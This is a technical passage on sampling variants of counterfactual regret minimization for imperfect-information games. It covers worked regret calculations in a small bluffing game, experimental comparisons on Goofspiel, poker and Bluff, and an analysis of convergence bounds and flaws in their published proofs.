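4. Subtract the estimated value of the current strategy from each of these values, and add the results to the regrets.

If $W = u_i(z)\,\pi_{-i}^\sigma(z[I])/q(z)$, the regret of the action $a$ that the play took at $I$ is

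$$\tilde r(I,a) = W\left(\pi^\sigma(z[I]a,\, z) - \pi^\sigma(z[I],\, z)\right)$$

where $z[I]a$ is the history just after $a$. The regret of every other action is $-W\,\pi^\sigma(z[I], z)$.

When the opponent's actions come from their current strategy, the opponent's and chance's probabilities cancel, as in external sampling, but the updating player's sampling probabilities stay in the denominator. The update therefore needs a sample of the opponent's play but not the strategy behind it. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) uses outcome sampling because the method works from complete plays and doesn't need a simulator that can return to a position and try another action.

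An iteration takes time proportional to the length of one play, however many actions the players have at each step.

### Player 2's regret for calling

The bluffing game shows how much noise each sampling scheme adds. At player 2's first update, both players choose between their two actions with equal probability, and the exact regret for calling is 1/4.

With external sampling, the algorithm draws a card and an action for player 1. If player 1 checks, which happens half the time, the walk ends before player 2's decision and the regret is 0. If player 1 bets, the algorithm tries both of player 2's replies. When the card is High, calling earns −2, folding earns −1, and the current strategy averages −1.5, so the regret for calling is −0.5. When the card is Low, calling earns 2, folding earns −1, and the current strategy averages 0.5, so the regret for calling is 1.5. Each of these two cases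 has probability 1/4, so the average regret is 1/4 · (−0.5) + 1/4 · 1.5 = 1/4.

With outcome sampling, suppose player 2's sampling strategy is also a coin flip. Each play that includes a bet then has probability 1/8. The opponent and chance reach each betting history with probability 1/4, so the algorithm multiplies the payoff by 1/4 ÷ 1/8 = 2. After High–bet–call, calling has an estimated value of −4 and folding has 0. The current strategy averages −2, so the regret for calling is −4 − (−2) = −2. After Low–bet–call, the regret is likewise +2. After either fold, calling has an estimated value of 0 and folding has −2. The current strategy averages −1, so the regret for calling is 0 − (−1) = +1. Plays where player 1 checks contribute zero, so the average regret is again (−2 + 2 + 1 + 1)/8 = 1/4.

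| Scheme | Sampled regret for calling | Variance | Histories visited on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full walk | 0.25 always | 0 | 11 |
| Chance sampling | −0.25 or +0.75, probability 1/2 each | 0.25 | 6 |
| External sampling | −0.5 or +1.5, probability 1/4 each; otherwise 0 | 0.5625 | 4 |
| Outcome sampling | −2, +2, +1 or +1, probability 1/8 each; otherwise 0 | 1.1875 | 3.5 |

Outcome sampling is noisier partly because it samples only one reply. After High–bet–fold, it gives calling a regret of +1, although calling would have lost 2, because it values the unsampled call at zero and the fold at −1. Only plays that include a call offset this error, by erring too far in the other direction.

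Sampling is not worthwhile in a game this small, because outcome sampling still visits about a third as many histories as a full walk and adds noise that a full walk doesn't have. In larger games, the reduction in histories visited is thousands of times greater.

### Four games in 2009

Lanctot and colleagues compared CFR with both new schemes on four games of roughly similar size. In Goofspiel, each player has seven cards and uses them to bid secretly for point cards. The version they tested reveals who won each bid but not which cards the players used. Latent Tic-Tac-Toe hides each move until the opponent has replied, and a move to an occupied square is lost. The other two games are One-Card Poker and Princess and Monster, the pursuit game on a three-by-three grid, where neither player can see the other.

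| Game | Histories | Information sets | CFR, one iteration | External sampling, one iteration | Outcome sampling, one iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goofspiel | 98.3 million | 3.3 million | 110 s | 150 ms | 150 µs |
| Latent Tic-Tac-Toe | 70.4 million | 16.0 million | 38 s | 70 ms | 62 µs |
| One-Card Poker | 22.4 million | 2,000 | 28 s | 99 µs | 46 µs |
| Princess and Monster | 91.8 million | 20,000 | 120 s | 28 ms | 85 µs |

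In Goofspiel, external sampling was about 730 times faster per iteration than CFR. The square-root estimate of this factor is nearly 10,000, but it is only an order-of-magnitude figure and leaves out overheads such as storing the opponent's drawn actions. In One-Card Poker the factor was about 280,000, because nearly all of that game's size comes from the cards and only a short round of betting remains after the algorithm draws a deal. For the same reason, external sampling took only twice as long as outcome sampling in that game.

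Faster iterations are useful only if the algorithm does not need proportionally more of them. Lanctot and colleagues therefore plotted exploitability against nodes touched, the total number of tree nodes an algorithm has visited. This measure does not depend on the machine, and the results were nearly the same when they used running time instead. In Goofspiel, both sampling schemes reduced exploitability below 0.5 after a few million nodes, less than a tenth of one full walk of the tree. CFR needed 2.5 billion nodes, or about 25 full walks. An exploitability of 0.5 still indicates only a rough approximation of equilibrium, because the worst possible value in this game is 2.

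External sampling beat CFR by a considerable margin in every game except Latent Tic-Tac-Toe. Outcome sampling performed best of all in Goofspiel but worse than CFR in Latent Tic-Tac-Toe.

Lanctot reran the comparison in 2013, adding chance sampling and a fifth game, Bluff, and offered explanations for both results. In this version of Goofspiel, the point cards come up in order from highest to lowest, so the first few bids matter most. Each iteration of outcome sampling updates the decisions at the top of the tree and touches few other nodes, so the algorithm learns the opening bids quickly.

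Latent Tic-Tac-Toe has many bad moves. CFR stops playing them after one or two walks and can then skip the subtrees below them. Outcome sampling has to keep exploring, so it keeps sampling those moves. It also did poorly in Bluff, where a high proportion of actions are bad and lead to large subtrees.

Sampling helped mostly early in a run. In One-Card Poker, Princess and Monster, and Goofspiel, the sampled versions started far ahead, but the curves eventually fell at comparable rates. This fits the theory, in which all three algorithms' average regret falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ in any fixed game.

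External sampling has since become the usual choice. In *Accelerating Nash Equilibrium Convergence in Monte Carlo Settings*, Ju, Hei and colleagues (2023) call it the most common form of MCCFR and attribute its popularity to its simplicity and strong performance. Li and colleagues (2026) built their method on it, changing only how the algorithm draws chance events.

### How much to explore

In the 2009 experiments, outcome sampling chose a uniformly random action with a fixed probability, the exploration rate, and otherwise followed the current strategy. Lanctot and colleagues found that an exploration rate of 0.6 worked well in all four games. They were surprised because their regret bound for outcome sampling is proportional to $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the lowest probability of sampling any play that the opponent and chance could lead to. The bound is smallest when the algorithm covers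 all plays evenly, and following the current strategy 40% of the time makes coverage less even. They concluded that some bias towards likely plays helps.

The bound must cover the worst case, so its proof replaces the probabilities in the numerator of each importance weight with 1, their maximum. In an actual run, a play that the current strategies rarely produce usually has a small numerator, so giving it a low sampling probability does less harm than the bound allows for.

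Each decision a player makes after an information set $I$ multiplies the weight at $I$ by the sampled action's current probability divided by its sampling probability. If the player has seven actions at each decision, this ratio can reach 7 under uniform sampling. Mixing uniform sampling with the current strategy at an exploration rate of 0.6 makes the sampling probability 0.6/7 plus 0.4 times the current probability, so the ratio never exceeds about 2.1. Over three later decisions, the product of the ratios can reach 343 under uniform sampling and about 9 under the mixture.

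The mixture does worse on actions the current strategy has dropped. Dividing the value of such an action at $I$ by its sampling probability multiplies it by 7/0.6, or about 12, instead of 7 under uniform sampling. At an exploration rate of 0.1 the multiplier would be 70, and at zero the algorithm would never sample the action again. An intermediate rate keeps these weights moderate while directing many of the samples to plays the current strategy favours.

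Lanctot later tested eight exploration rates from 0.2 to 1 on six-card Goofspiel and on Bluff with one die per player. Rates between 0.5 and 0.8 worked well, and 0.6 was a good choice overall. Lanctot also tested a version that uses each sampled play to update both players at once, which requires one fewer walk through the game. This version was slow or erratic at rates above 0.6, and Lanctot suspected that so much exploration made the additions to the average strategy too noisy. Even at lower rates, it was no faster than updating the players in turn.

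A fixed exploration rate applies equally to all actions, including those the player has good reason to avoid. Balanced sampling aims to cover all plays evenly by sampling each action in proportion to the number of plays below it. The average strategy can also guide which actions to sample.

### Average strategy sampling

External sampling still follows every action of the updating player. In no-limit poker, where players may bet any number of their chips, a player with 40 chips can have almost 40 actions at a single decision. In *Efficient Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization in Games with Many Player Actions* (2012), Gibson, Burch and colleagues proposed following only some of these actions.

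The sampling scheme is based on the weights that link local regrets to overall regret. Information sets that the best fixed strategy never plays towards have a weight of zero, so the algorithm should take most of its samples elsewhere. The best fixed strategy is not known in advance, but in a two-player zero-sum game each player's average strategy can approximate it, because the average strategies approach an equilibrium and so get closer to being best responses to each other.

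Average strategy sampling draws chance events and the opponent's actions as external sampling does. At the updating player's decisions, it decides separately for each action whether to follow it, with probability

$$\rho(I,a) = \max\left\{\epsilon,\; \frac{\beta + \tau\, s_I[a]}{\beta + \sum_b s_I[b]}\right\}$$

or with probability 1 if the formula gives more than 1 or the denominator is zero. Here $s_I[a]$ is the running sum from which the algorithm computes the average strategy. The three parameters have separate jobs:

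- $\epsilon$ is the minimum probability of following any action.
- $\tau$ sets a threshold. The algorithm always follows an action that the average strategy plays with probability $1/\tau$ or more.
- $\beta$ increases exploration early on, when the average strategy is still a poor guide.

Gibson and colleagues settled on $\epsilon = 0.05$, $\tau = 1000$ and $\beta = 10^6$. All the sums start at zero, so the fraction equals 1 and the algorithm follows every action. If an action's sum stays at zero, its probability of being sampled falls to one half when the other actions' sums total one million, and to the minimum of 0.05 when they total 19 million. An action that the average strategy plays at least one time in a thousand keeps a probability of 1.

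The opponent's and chance's probabilities cancel as before, but the updating player's sampling probabilities do not. The algorithm multiplies these as it moves down the game tree, then divides the payoff by their product when it reaches the end of the game. It assigns a value of zero to actions it does not follow. It also divides its additions to the opponent's average strategy by the same product, because it no longer reaches all the points in the game that external sampling would.

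In the bluffing game, player 1 soon learns always to bet with High, and the algorithm eventually follows High–check only one time in twenty. When it does, it counts the payoff of 1 as 20. Suppose the algorithm samples a call from player 2, so that the bet earns 2. The sampled regret for checking is then 20 − 2 = 18 one time in twenty, and 0 − 2 = −2 otherwise. The average is 0.05 · 18 + 0.95 · (−2) = −1, the same as external sampling gives for that call. Following High–check less often saves work on a bad action but makes the estimate of its regret noisier. The saving is trivial here because checking ends the game, but in no-limit poker each action may have millions of histories below it.

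Gibson and colleagues tested average strategy sampling on a two-round version of no-limit hold'em, with the cards sorted into five groups per round to keep the game manageable. They used eleven versions of the game, with starting stacks from 20 to 40 chips in steps of two, and larger stacks allowed more actions. In the 36-chip game, which has about 68 million information sets and 5 billion histories, average strategy sampling ended with an exploitability 54% lower than that of external sampling after the same number of visited nodes. With 20 or 22 chips, the two methods and chance sampling differed little after about 3.16 trillion nodes. The advantage of average strategy sampling mostly grew with the size of the game, as expected, since it saves work on the player's own actions. Outcome sampling did so much worse that they left it out of the comparison across stack sizes.

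They also ran all four sampling schemes on two sizes of Bluff. With one die per player, the game has about 24,000 information sets and 294,000 histories. With two dice against one, it has 3.5 million information sets and 66 million histories. Average strategy sampling converged fastest in both. They had chosen the parameters in the 30-chip poker game and used them unchanged everywhere else, so the parameters were not tuned to Bluff.

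### Public chance sampling

Johanson and colleagues instead sampled fewer chance events than chance sampling does. They divided chance events into public ones, which both players see, and private ones, which only one player sees. In Texas hold'em, the shared cards on the table are public and each player's own two cards are private. Their method, public chance sampling, draws only the public events. It keeps every possible private hand of both players and follows all their actions. The probabilities of the public events cancel, and those of the private events stay in the calculation as weights.

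Following every combination of hands separately would be very slow, but the algorithm can handle them together because a player's strategy cannot depend on cards the player has not seen. It walks the public tree, which contains only what both players can observe. On the way down, it carries a list for each player of the probabilities of reaching the current point with each possible hand. On the way back up, it returns a value for each of the updating player's hands. One walk therefore updates every hand consistent with the public cards. This works only if the available actions do not depend on the private chance events, as in poker.

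The bluffing game's only chance event is private, so public chance sampling draws no samples and gives the exact regret of 1/4, as a full walk does. Unlike a full walk, it handles High and Low together, so after the deal it visits five public positions instead of ten histories.

The slowest step is at the end of a play, where $n$ possible hands for each player make $n^2$ pairs to compare. Johanson and colleagues reduced this to about $n$ steps by using the structure of the payoffs, a technique from their earlier work on fast best-response calculation. In Bluff, each player rolls dice in secret and the players make rising bids about all the dice, until one of them challenges the last bid. Suppose both players have two dice and the last bid claims three fives, with stars counting as any number. Each player has 21 distinct rolls, which makes 441 pairs, but the result depends only on whether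 each player holds zero, one or two matching dice. The algorithm adds up the opponent's probabilities for each of these three counts, computes a payoff for each of the player's own three counts, and looks up the payoff for each of the player's 21 rolls. In poker, it can use the ranking of the hands from weakest to strongest instead.

Johanson and colleagues also tried two intermediate schemes. One keeps all of the updating player's hands but draws a single hand for the opponent, so it updates many information sets with noisy estimates. The other draws a single hand for the updating player and keeps all of the opponent's, so it makes fewer but more accurate updates. Each needs about $n$ steps at the end of a play. Public chance sampling needs the same number, but it updates many information sets and does so accurately.

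On two shortened forms of hold'em, with 16 million and 94 million information sets, both intermediate schemes took longer to converge than chance sampling, while public chance sampling converged much faster. Full Texas hold'em had to be simplified by sorting hands into groups of similar strength, and the result depended on the number of groups. With five groups per round and 3.6 million information sets, chance sampling was faster. As the number of groups increased to 8, 10 and 12, public chance sampling caught up and then overtook it. With few groups, many of the hands that public chance sampling updates in one walk share the same stored strategy, so part of the extra work is redundant.

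In Bluff with two dice each, which has 352 million information sets, all the rolls are private, so public chance sampling has nothing to sample and each iteration makes the same updates as a full CFR iteration. It does this in one pass through the bidding, whereas ordinary CFR would need 441, one for each pair of rolls. Public chance sampling still converged significantly faster than chance sampling in this game. Johanson and colleagues did not compare it with external sampling, so their results do not show which of the two is better for a given game. Lanctot reports that the University of Alberta's poker group used external sampling for three-player limit and no-limit poker, while an implementation of public chance sampling won the 2012 competition in two-player limit poker.

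Davis and colleagues combined the public tree with outcome sampling in a method called public outcome sampling. It draws a single path through the public tree, including the players' actions, and keeps every private hand along the way. Each iteration visits only the public positions in one play but updates every hand that could have led to them.

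## The conditions under which sampling converges to equilibrium

All of these sampling schemes share one convergence argument. It has four steps, and only step 2 is an addition to the argument for exact CFR:

1. Regret matching keeps the sampled regrets low at every information set.
2. The errors in the sampled regrets tend to cancel over many rounds, so the true regrets are low as well.
3. Low regret at every information set gives each player low overall regret.
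4. If both players have low overall regret, their average strategies are close to an equilibrium.

The steps rely on these conditions:

| Condition | What it does in the proof |
|---|---|
| Two players, zero sum | Makes the players' earnings cancel when their regrets are added, which leaves exploitability |
| Both players' regrets refer to the same pairs of strategies | Needed for the same cancellation |
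| Perfect recall | Splits overall regret into regrets at information sets, and limits how many information sets one sample can affect |
| A no-regret rule at every information set | Keeps the sampled regrets low, whatever values the samples produce |
| Estimates unbiased given the past | Makes errors from different rounds cancel on average |
| Estimates bounded | Limits the sampled regrets and the size of each error |
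| Sampling probability of at least δ for every relevant terminal history | Prevents bias from missing histories, and keeps importance weights below 1/δ |

A terminal history is relevant to a player's update if the opponent's and chance's actions could lead to it.

The cancellation in step 4 fails in games with more than two players or without a zero sum, where low regret does not generally lead to a Nash equilibrium. Alternating updates can also break it in a two-player zero-sum game. The 2009 pseudocode changes player 1's strategy before it draws player 2's sample, so the two regrets refer to slightly different pairs of strategies. The repair by Burch and colleagues solves this when values are exact, because a regret-matching update then never lowers a player's payoff against the opponent's current strategy, but a sampled update can lower it. Suppose both players in the bluffing game choose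 their actions by coin flip, and in player 1's first sample, player 1 bluffs with Low and player 2 calls. Player 1 then stops bluffing, which lowers its payoff because a bluff averages −1/2 against this opponent and a check loses 1. An implementation can avoid the problem by computing both players' updates before it changes either strategy.

The sampled proofs also use perfect recall to show that a complete plan for the opponent and chance can lead to at most one information set in each group, where a player's information sets are grouped by the actions the player took to reach them. If the player repeats a group's actions regardless of what happens, the fixed plan produces a single play, which cannot pass through two different information sets that both follow the same number of the player's own actions. In One-Card Poker with 500 cards, for example, player 1 has 500 information sets before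 the first bet, but any one deal leads to only one of them.

Regret matching also has a bound that allows the range of sampled values to vary widely from round to round. If the values of the actions at an information set differ by at most $\Delta_t$ on round $t$, the total regret there is at most $\sqrt{|A|\sum_t \Delta_t^2}$, so wider ranges raise the bound.

### When the samples miss a history

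Suppose a faulty sampler for the bluffing game never considers the two plays in which player 1 bets with Low, so $q(z) = 0$ for both. It considers the other four plays (Low–check and the three that start with High) on every iteration, so $q(z) = 1$ for each of them and the estimates contain no random noise.

At player 2's first update, when both players flip coins, the missing plays change the values like this:

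| | Value of calling | Value of folding | Regret for calling |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six plays | 0 | −1/2 | +1/4 |
| Without the Low bets | −1/2 | −1/4 | −1/8 |

Player 2 sees only strong bets, so the regret for calling has the wrong sign. Player 2 always folds from the second iteration on, and more iterations do not help because each one repeats the error.

Player 1 can now win 1 per game by betting every hand, instead of the game's value of 1/3. The algorithm's player 1 learns to do this, but from a faulty estimate. With no plays to evaluate, the sampled value of betting with Low is zero, which is higher than the −1/2 for checking. The average strategies approach "always bet" and "always fold". Their exploitability approaches 1, since player 1 can win 1 against a player who always folds, and player 2 can break even by calling every bet.

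A best-response calculation on the full game would detect the failure, but it does not show up in the algorithm's own totals. Player 2's average sampled regret goes to zero because folding is the right reply to someone who bets only with High. The true average regret approaches 1 because calling every bet would have averaged 0 instead of −1.

Sampling the missing plays with a small probability δ restores the guarantee, but learning is slow and erratic. Suppose the sampler adds the two Low bets at random on one iteration in 1,000. They then take 1,000 iterations on average to appear, and until then the run goes exactly as before. When they do appear, they get an importance weight of 1,000. If they first appear after about 1,000 iterations, player 2's accumulated regret for calling jumps from about −500 to about +1,000 in one update, and player 2 switches from always folding to always calling.

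### The 2009 bounds

Lanctot and colleagues proved a regret bound for each of their two sampling schemes. For external sampling, with probability at least $1-p$,

$$\frac{R_i^T}{T} \;\le\; \left(1+\frac{\sqrt2}{\sqrt p}\right)\frac{\Delta\,M_i\sqrt{|A_i|}}{\sqrt T}$$

For outcome sampling, the bound has an extra factor of $1/\delta$:

$$\frac{R_i^T}{T} \;\le\; \left(1+\frac{\sqrt2}{\sqrt p}\right)\frac{1}{\delta}\cdot\frac{\Delta\,M_i\sqrt{|A_i|}}{\sqrt T}$$

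Without the factors containing $p$ and $\delta$, both bounds equal the bound for exact CFR. The user chooses $p$, the acceptable probability that the bound fails. The factor in parentheses is about 7.3 for $p = 0.05$, about 15 for $p = 0.01$, and about 1,415 for $p = 10^{-6}$. Each bound covers one player, and exploitability is the sum of both players' average regrets, so the combined bound can fail with probability up to $2p$.

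The constant $M_i = \sum_B \sqrt{|B|}$ comes from the tightened bound for exact CFR, where each $B$ is a group of information sets that follow the same actions by player $i$. In One-Card Poker, player 1 acts at the start and may act again if player 2 bets after a check. This gives two groups of 500 information sets, one set per card, so $M_1 = 2\sqrt{500} \approx 45$. Player 2 also has 1,000 information sets, but reaches all of them without having acted before, so they form one group and $M_2 = \sqrt{1000} \approx 32$. The constant is much larger relative to the number of information sets in Princess and Monster, where players see little besides their own moves and few information sets share a group. There $M_1$ is 9,541, although the two players together have only about 20,000 information sets.

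The factor $1/\delta$ is an upper limit on the importance weights. Under outcome sampling, the probabilities of all the plays add up to 1. If every play is relevant, $\delta$ is at most one divided by the number of plays, so $1/\delta$ is at least 6 in the bluffing game, which has 6 plays.

External sampling has no such factor, because its sampling probabilities cancel out of the estimates, however small they are. When outcome sampling draws the opponent's actions from the current strategy, the opponent's probabilities also cancel, leaving only the updating player's sampling probabilities in the weights. The current strategy can make a relevant play arbitrarily rare, so no fixed δ may satisfy the condition as printed, but a lower bound on the updating player's sampling probabilities is enough. With two actions and an exploration rate of 0.6, a player samples each action with probability at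 least 0.3. Each player in the bluffing game acts at most once, so no weight exceeds 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

The outcome-sampling bound also assumes that payoffs are not far from zero relative to their range Δ. Outcome sampling gives unsampled actions a value of zero, so the difference between two estimates depends on the size of the payoff. If every payoff to player 1 were between 10 and 11, Δ would be 1, but the estimates for two actions could differ by more than 10 before weighting. Subtracting a constant from the payoffs fixes this without changing the players' choices.

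### Where the failure probability enters

Lanctot, Waugh and colleagues prove both bounds in two parts in *Supplemental Material for Monte Carlo Sampling for Regret Minimization in Extensive Games*. One part shows that the sampled regrets are low. A sample affects at most one information set in each group, and its weights are at most $1/\delta$, so the squared ranges in a group sum to at most $T\Delta^2/\delta^2$ over $T$ rounds. Combining this with the regret-matching bound gives a factor of $\sqrt{|B|}$ for each group, and summing these factors over the groups gives $M_i$. This part of the proof accounts for the 1 in $1+\sqrt2/\sqrt p$.

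The other part bounds the difference between the sampled and true regrets. Let $e_t$ be the error in one action's sampled regret on round $t$. The square of the total error is

$$\Big(\sum_{t=1}^T e_t\Big)^2 = \sum_{t=1}^T e_t^2 \;+\; 2\sum_{s<t} e_s\,e_t$$

On round $t$ the estimate is unbiased whatever happened earlier, so the error $e_t$ averages zero for any given value of an earlier error $e_s$, and so does the product $e_s e_t$. The expected square of the total error is therefore the sum of the $T$ expected squared errors, which grows in proportion to $T$. The total error then typically grows in proportion to $\sqrt T$, and the average error shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$.

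In the bluffing game, player 2's first regret for calling has a variance of 0.5625 under external sampling, or a standard deviation of 0.75. If both players kept choosing their actions by coin flip for 10,000 iterations, the total error would have a standard deviation of 75, and the average error a standard deviation of 0.0075. A bias of 0.1 in every iteration would still leave the average off by 0.1, however many there were.

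The proof uses Markov's inequality to turn a typical error into a probabilistic guarantee. A nonnegative quantity exceeds $1/p$ times its average with probability at most $p$, because exceeding it more often would require a higher average. The squared error is therefore at most $1/p$ times its average with probability at least $1-p$. Taking the square root gives the factor $1/\sqrt p$.

This guarantee is pessimistic because it relies on Markov's inequality. With $p = 0.01$, it allows for an error of ten standard deviations, or 0.075 in the coin-flipping example. The sum of so many independent errors closely follows a bell curve, and it exceeds its average by more than 2.3 standard deviations only about 1% of the time.

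The last line of the proof contains a mistake. To combine the two parts, it uses the inequality $M_i \ge \sqrt{|\mathcal I_i|\,|\mathcal B_i|}$, where $|\mathcal B_i|$ is the number of groups. The true inequality runs the other way, and the two sides are equal only when all the groups have the same size. With 100 groups of one information set and one group of 10,000, $M_i$ is 200 and the right-hand side is 1,010. The preceding line of the proof is sound and gives

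$$\frac{R_i^T}{T} \;\le\; \left(M_i+\frac{\sqrt{2\,|\mathcal I_i|\,|\mathcal B_i|}}{\sqrt p}\right)\frac{1}{\delta}\cdot\frac{\Delta\sqrt{|A_i|}}{\sqrt T}$$

with $\delta = 1$ for external sampling. The bound still shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$, and for the bluffing game and One-Card Poker it is the same as the printed one, because their groups are equal in size. But Lanctot and colleagues also concluded that external sampling needs only a constant factor more iterations than exact CFR, with a constant that depends on $p$ alone. In the corrected bound, the constant depends on the structure of the game as well.

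### A martingale proof

In *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games*, Farina, Kroer and Sandholm (2020) replaced $1/\sqrt p$ with $\sqrt{\log(1/p)}$. They write a player's strategy as a vector with one entry for each action at each information set. Each entry is the product of the player's own probabilities of taking that action and the actions leading to it. Expected payoffs are linear in this vector, so a sample only has to estimate the coefficients.

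For any comparison strategy $u$ chosen before the run starts, let $d_t$ be the true gain on round $t$ from playing $u$ instead of the current strategy, minus the estimated gain. Over $T$ rounds, these differences sum to $R^T(u) - \tilde R^T(u)$, the true regret for not playing $u$ minus the regret on the estimated payoffs. The current strategy depends only on earlier samples, and the new estimate is unbiased given those samples, so $d_t$ averages zero whatever came before. This makes the differences a martingale difference sequence, like a gambler's winnings from a series of fair bets, even if the gambler chooses each stake after seeing the earlier results.

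The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality limits how far such a sum can drift. If no $d_t$ is larger than $c$ in either direction, the sum reaches $s$ with probability at most $e^{-s^2/(2Tc^2)}$. Setting this probability equal to $p$ and solving for $s$ gives, with probability at least $1-p$,

$$R^T(u) \;\le\; \tilde R^T(u) + (\Delta+\tilde\Delta)\sqrt{2T\log(1/p)}$$

where $\tilde\Delta$ is the largest difference that one round's estimated payoffs can show between any two of the player's strategies.

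This proof also uses Markov's inequality, but the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality applies it to an exponential of the total error, which grows much faster than the square of the error. Reducing $p$ from 0.01 to one in a million multiplies $1/\sqrt p$ by 100 but $\sqrt{\log(1/p)}$ by only about 1.7.

The argument works for any regret minimizer, not just regret matching, whose next strategy depends only on past estimates, used with any sampling scheme whose estimates are bounded and unbiased given the past. For external sampling, $\tilde\Delta = \Delta$, because each estimate is the player's actual payoff against one complete plan for the opponent and chance. The same holds if the algorithm samples only chance or only the opponent.

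For outcome sampling, $\tilde\Delta$ is Δ divided by the smallest entry in the updating player's sampling strategy. To keep that entry from becoming too small, Farina and colleagues sample each action in proportion to the number of ways the player's own sequence of actions can end after it. For example, a player who faces up to ten decisions in a row, each between stopping and continuing, can finish in eleven ways. Uniform sampling reaches the longest sequences with probability 1/1,024, while this balanced strategy reaches each of the eleven endings with probability 1/11, which reduces $\tilde\Delta$ from 1,024Δ to 11Δ. In any game, the balanced strategy's smallest entry is at least one divided by the total number of actions at all the player's information sets, a lower bound of 1/20 in this example.

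The bound still contains $\tilde R^T(u)$, the regret on the estimated payoffs, which must be bounded separately. For regret matching with external sampling, the 2009 proof bounds it by $\Delta M_i\sqrt{|A_i|\,T}$. The overall bound therefore still depends on $M_i$, but $M_i$ no longer multiplies the sampling-error term. With outcome sampling, larger importance weights increase both terms. Farina and colleagues point out that a higher $p$ therefore cannot compensate for a large $\tilde\Delta$. They also give a version of the bound that uses the variance of the estimates instead of their largest possible size. Gibson and colleagues had earlier studied how variance affects convergence.

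### The best response depends on the samples

The martingale inequality holds with probability $1-p$ for any single comparison strategy $u$ chosen before the run. But exploitability depends on the best responses to the average strategies, which depend on the samples, so these responses may be strategies for which the errors happened to be unusually large. Similarly, a person who tosses a fair coin ten times has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all heads, but if 1,000 people each do this, the chance that at least one gets all heads is about 62%.

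In the February 2020 preprint, Farina and colleagues move from an inequality for fixed comparison strategies to a bound on exploitability by remarking that the inequality holds for all strategies. The version published at the ICML conference later that year keeps this step unchanged. The inequality holds for each strategy separately, each with its own chance of failure. The bound on exploitability needs it to hold for all strategies at once, which does not follow. The resulting proposition also has the fixed strategies on its right-hand side, although the exploitability on the left does not depend on them.

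A union bound closes the gap. Regret is linear in $u$, so one of the player's pure strategies, which choose a single action at each information set, is always among the best comparisons. If there are $N_i$ of them, allow each a failure probability of $p/N_i$. The chance that the inequality fails for any of them is then at most $p$, so with probability at least $1-p$

$$\max_u R^T(u) \;\le\; \max_u \tilde R^T(u) + (\Delta+\tilde\Delta)\sqrt{2T\log(N_i/p)}$$

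The rate in $T$ is the same as before. A player has at most $|A_i|^{|\mathcal I_i|}$ pure strategies, so $\log(N_i/p)$ is at most $|\mathcal I_i|\log|A_i| + \log(1/p)$.

With $p = 0.01$, the correction increases the sampling term by 14% for Player 1 in the bluffing game, who has four pure strategies. For a player with 1,000 information sets and two actions at each, it makes the sampling term about 12 times as large. The effect on the whole bound is smaller. With external sampling and regret matching, the bound on $\tilde R$ already contains $M_i\sqrt{|A_i|}$, where $M_i$ is at least $\sqrt{|\mathcal I_i|}$. The extra term from the union bound is at most about 1.7 times $M_i\sqrt{|A_i|}$.

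The 2009 proof avoids this gap by bounding the errors for all actions at all information sets together. Its weakness is the factor $1/\sqrt p$. With the union bound, the martingale proof also covers every comparison strategy, and it still has a logarithm in place of that factor.

### Other learning rules

Because their proof allows any regret minimizer, Farina and colleagues tested two standard alternatives to regret matching. Follow-the-regularized-leader (FTRL) chooses the strategy with the best total estimated payoff so far, minus a penalty for extreme strategies. Online mirror descent (OMD) uses only the latest estimate and penalizes moving far from the previous strategy. Both have a step size η that controls how strongly they react to new estimates, and both choose a strategy for the whole game instead of running a separate learner at each information set.

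Player 2's first update in the bluffing game shows the effect of the step size η. With exact values of 0 for calling and −1/2 for folding, regret matching switches immediately to always calling. FTRL with the usual entropy penalty plays each action with probability proportional to $e^{\eta v}$, where $v$ is the action's total value, so Player 2 calls with probability 0.51 for η = 0.1, 0.62 for η = 1, and 0.99 for η = 10.

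The experiments used small versions of four games: Battleship, Goofspiel, Leduc poker, and a search game in which an attacker tries to cross a graph without meeting two patrols. They ran the search game with limits of four and five turns. Each run visited as many nodes as 25 iterations of exact CFR. In the table, MCCFR stands for the sampled algorithm with regret matching:

| Game | Nodes in the tree | External sampling | Balanced outcome sampling |
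|---|---|---|---|
| Battleship | 732,607 | OMD best; FTRL also ahead of MCCFR | All about equal by the end |
| Goofspiel, four cards | 54,421 | MCCFR slightly ahead of FTRL; OMD well behind | MCCFR well ahead |
| Leduc poker, 13 ranks | 166,336 | FTRL slightly ahead of MCCFR; OMD well behind | FTRL overtook MCCFR late; OMD well behind |
| Search, four turns | 21,613 | FTRL well ahead; others about equal | Too noisy to judge |
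| Search, five turns | 87,972 | FTRL slightly ahead | MCCFR well ahead |

With external sampling, FTRL did better than MCCFR in four of the five games, but with outcome sampling, MCCFR did better overall. Farina and colleagues suspect that the noisier estimates from outcome sampling make FTRL and OMD more sensitive to the step size. They had already averaged 100 sampled plays for each estimate to reduce this problem.

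The comparison somewhat favours FTRL and OMD, because Farina and colleagues tried four step sizes, from 0.1 to 100, and plotted only the best one for each game. In most games where FTRL or OMD beat MCCFR, only that step size did so. Regret matching has no step size to tune, so someone could use it on a new game without trial runs. But the four step sizes were ten times apart, and finer tuning might improve FTRL and OMD further. The runs were also short, so they show which method makes faster early progress, but not which would reach a very low exploitability first.

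### What converges

These theorems concern the average strategy after a number of iterations $T$ fixed before the run. With high probability, the strategy's exploitability is below a bound that shrinks as $T$ grows. The theorems do not rule out that a single run continued forever would exceed the bound infinitely often.

Setting $p = 1/T^2$ in the logarithmic bound makes the allowed failure probability shrink as the run goes on. The sum of these probabilities over all $T$ is finite, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, the bound fails for only finitely many values of $T$, with probability 1. Because $\log(1/p)$ is now $2\log T$, the sampling error in the average regret is proportional to $\sqrt{(\log T)/T}$, which still goes to zero. The exploitability of the average strategy therefore converges to zero with probability 1.

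The same choice of $p$ does not work in the 2009 bound, because $1/\sqrt p$ would equal $T$ and the bound would grow with the length of the run. One can still prove almost sure convergence from this bound, but the argument is longer. One applies the bound only at $T = 1, 4, 9, 16, \dots$, with a $p$ that shrinks more slowly, such as $T^{-3/4}$, and then uses the fact that the average regret changes very little between consecutive squares.

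When exploitability converges to zero, the average strategies approach the set of equilibria. If a game has several equilibria, the theorems do not determine which one a run will approach, or whether it will settle on one. The bluffing game has only one equilibrium, so player 1's average probability of bluffing converges to 1/3 and player 2's average probability of calling converges to 2/3.

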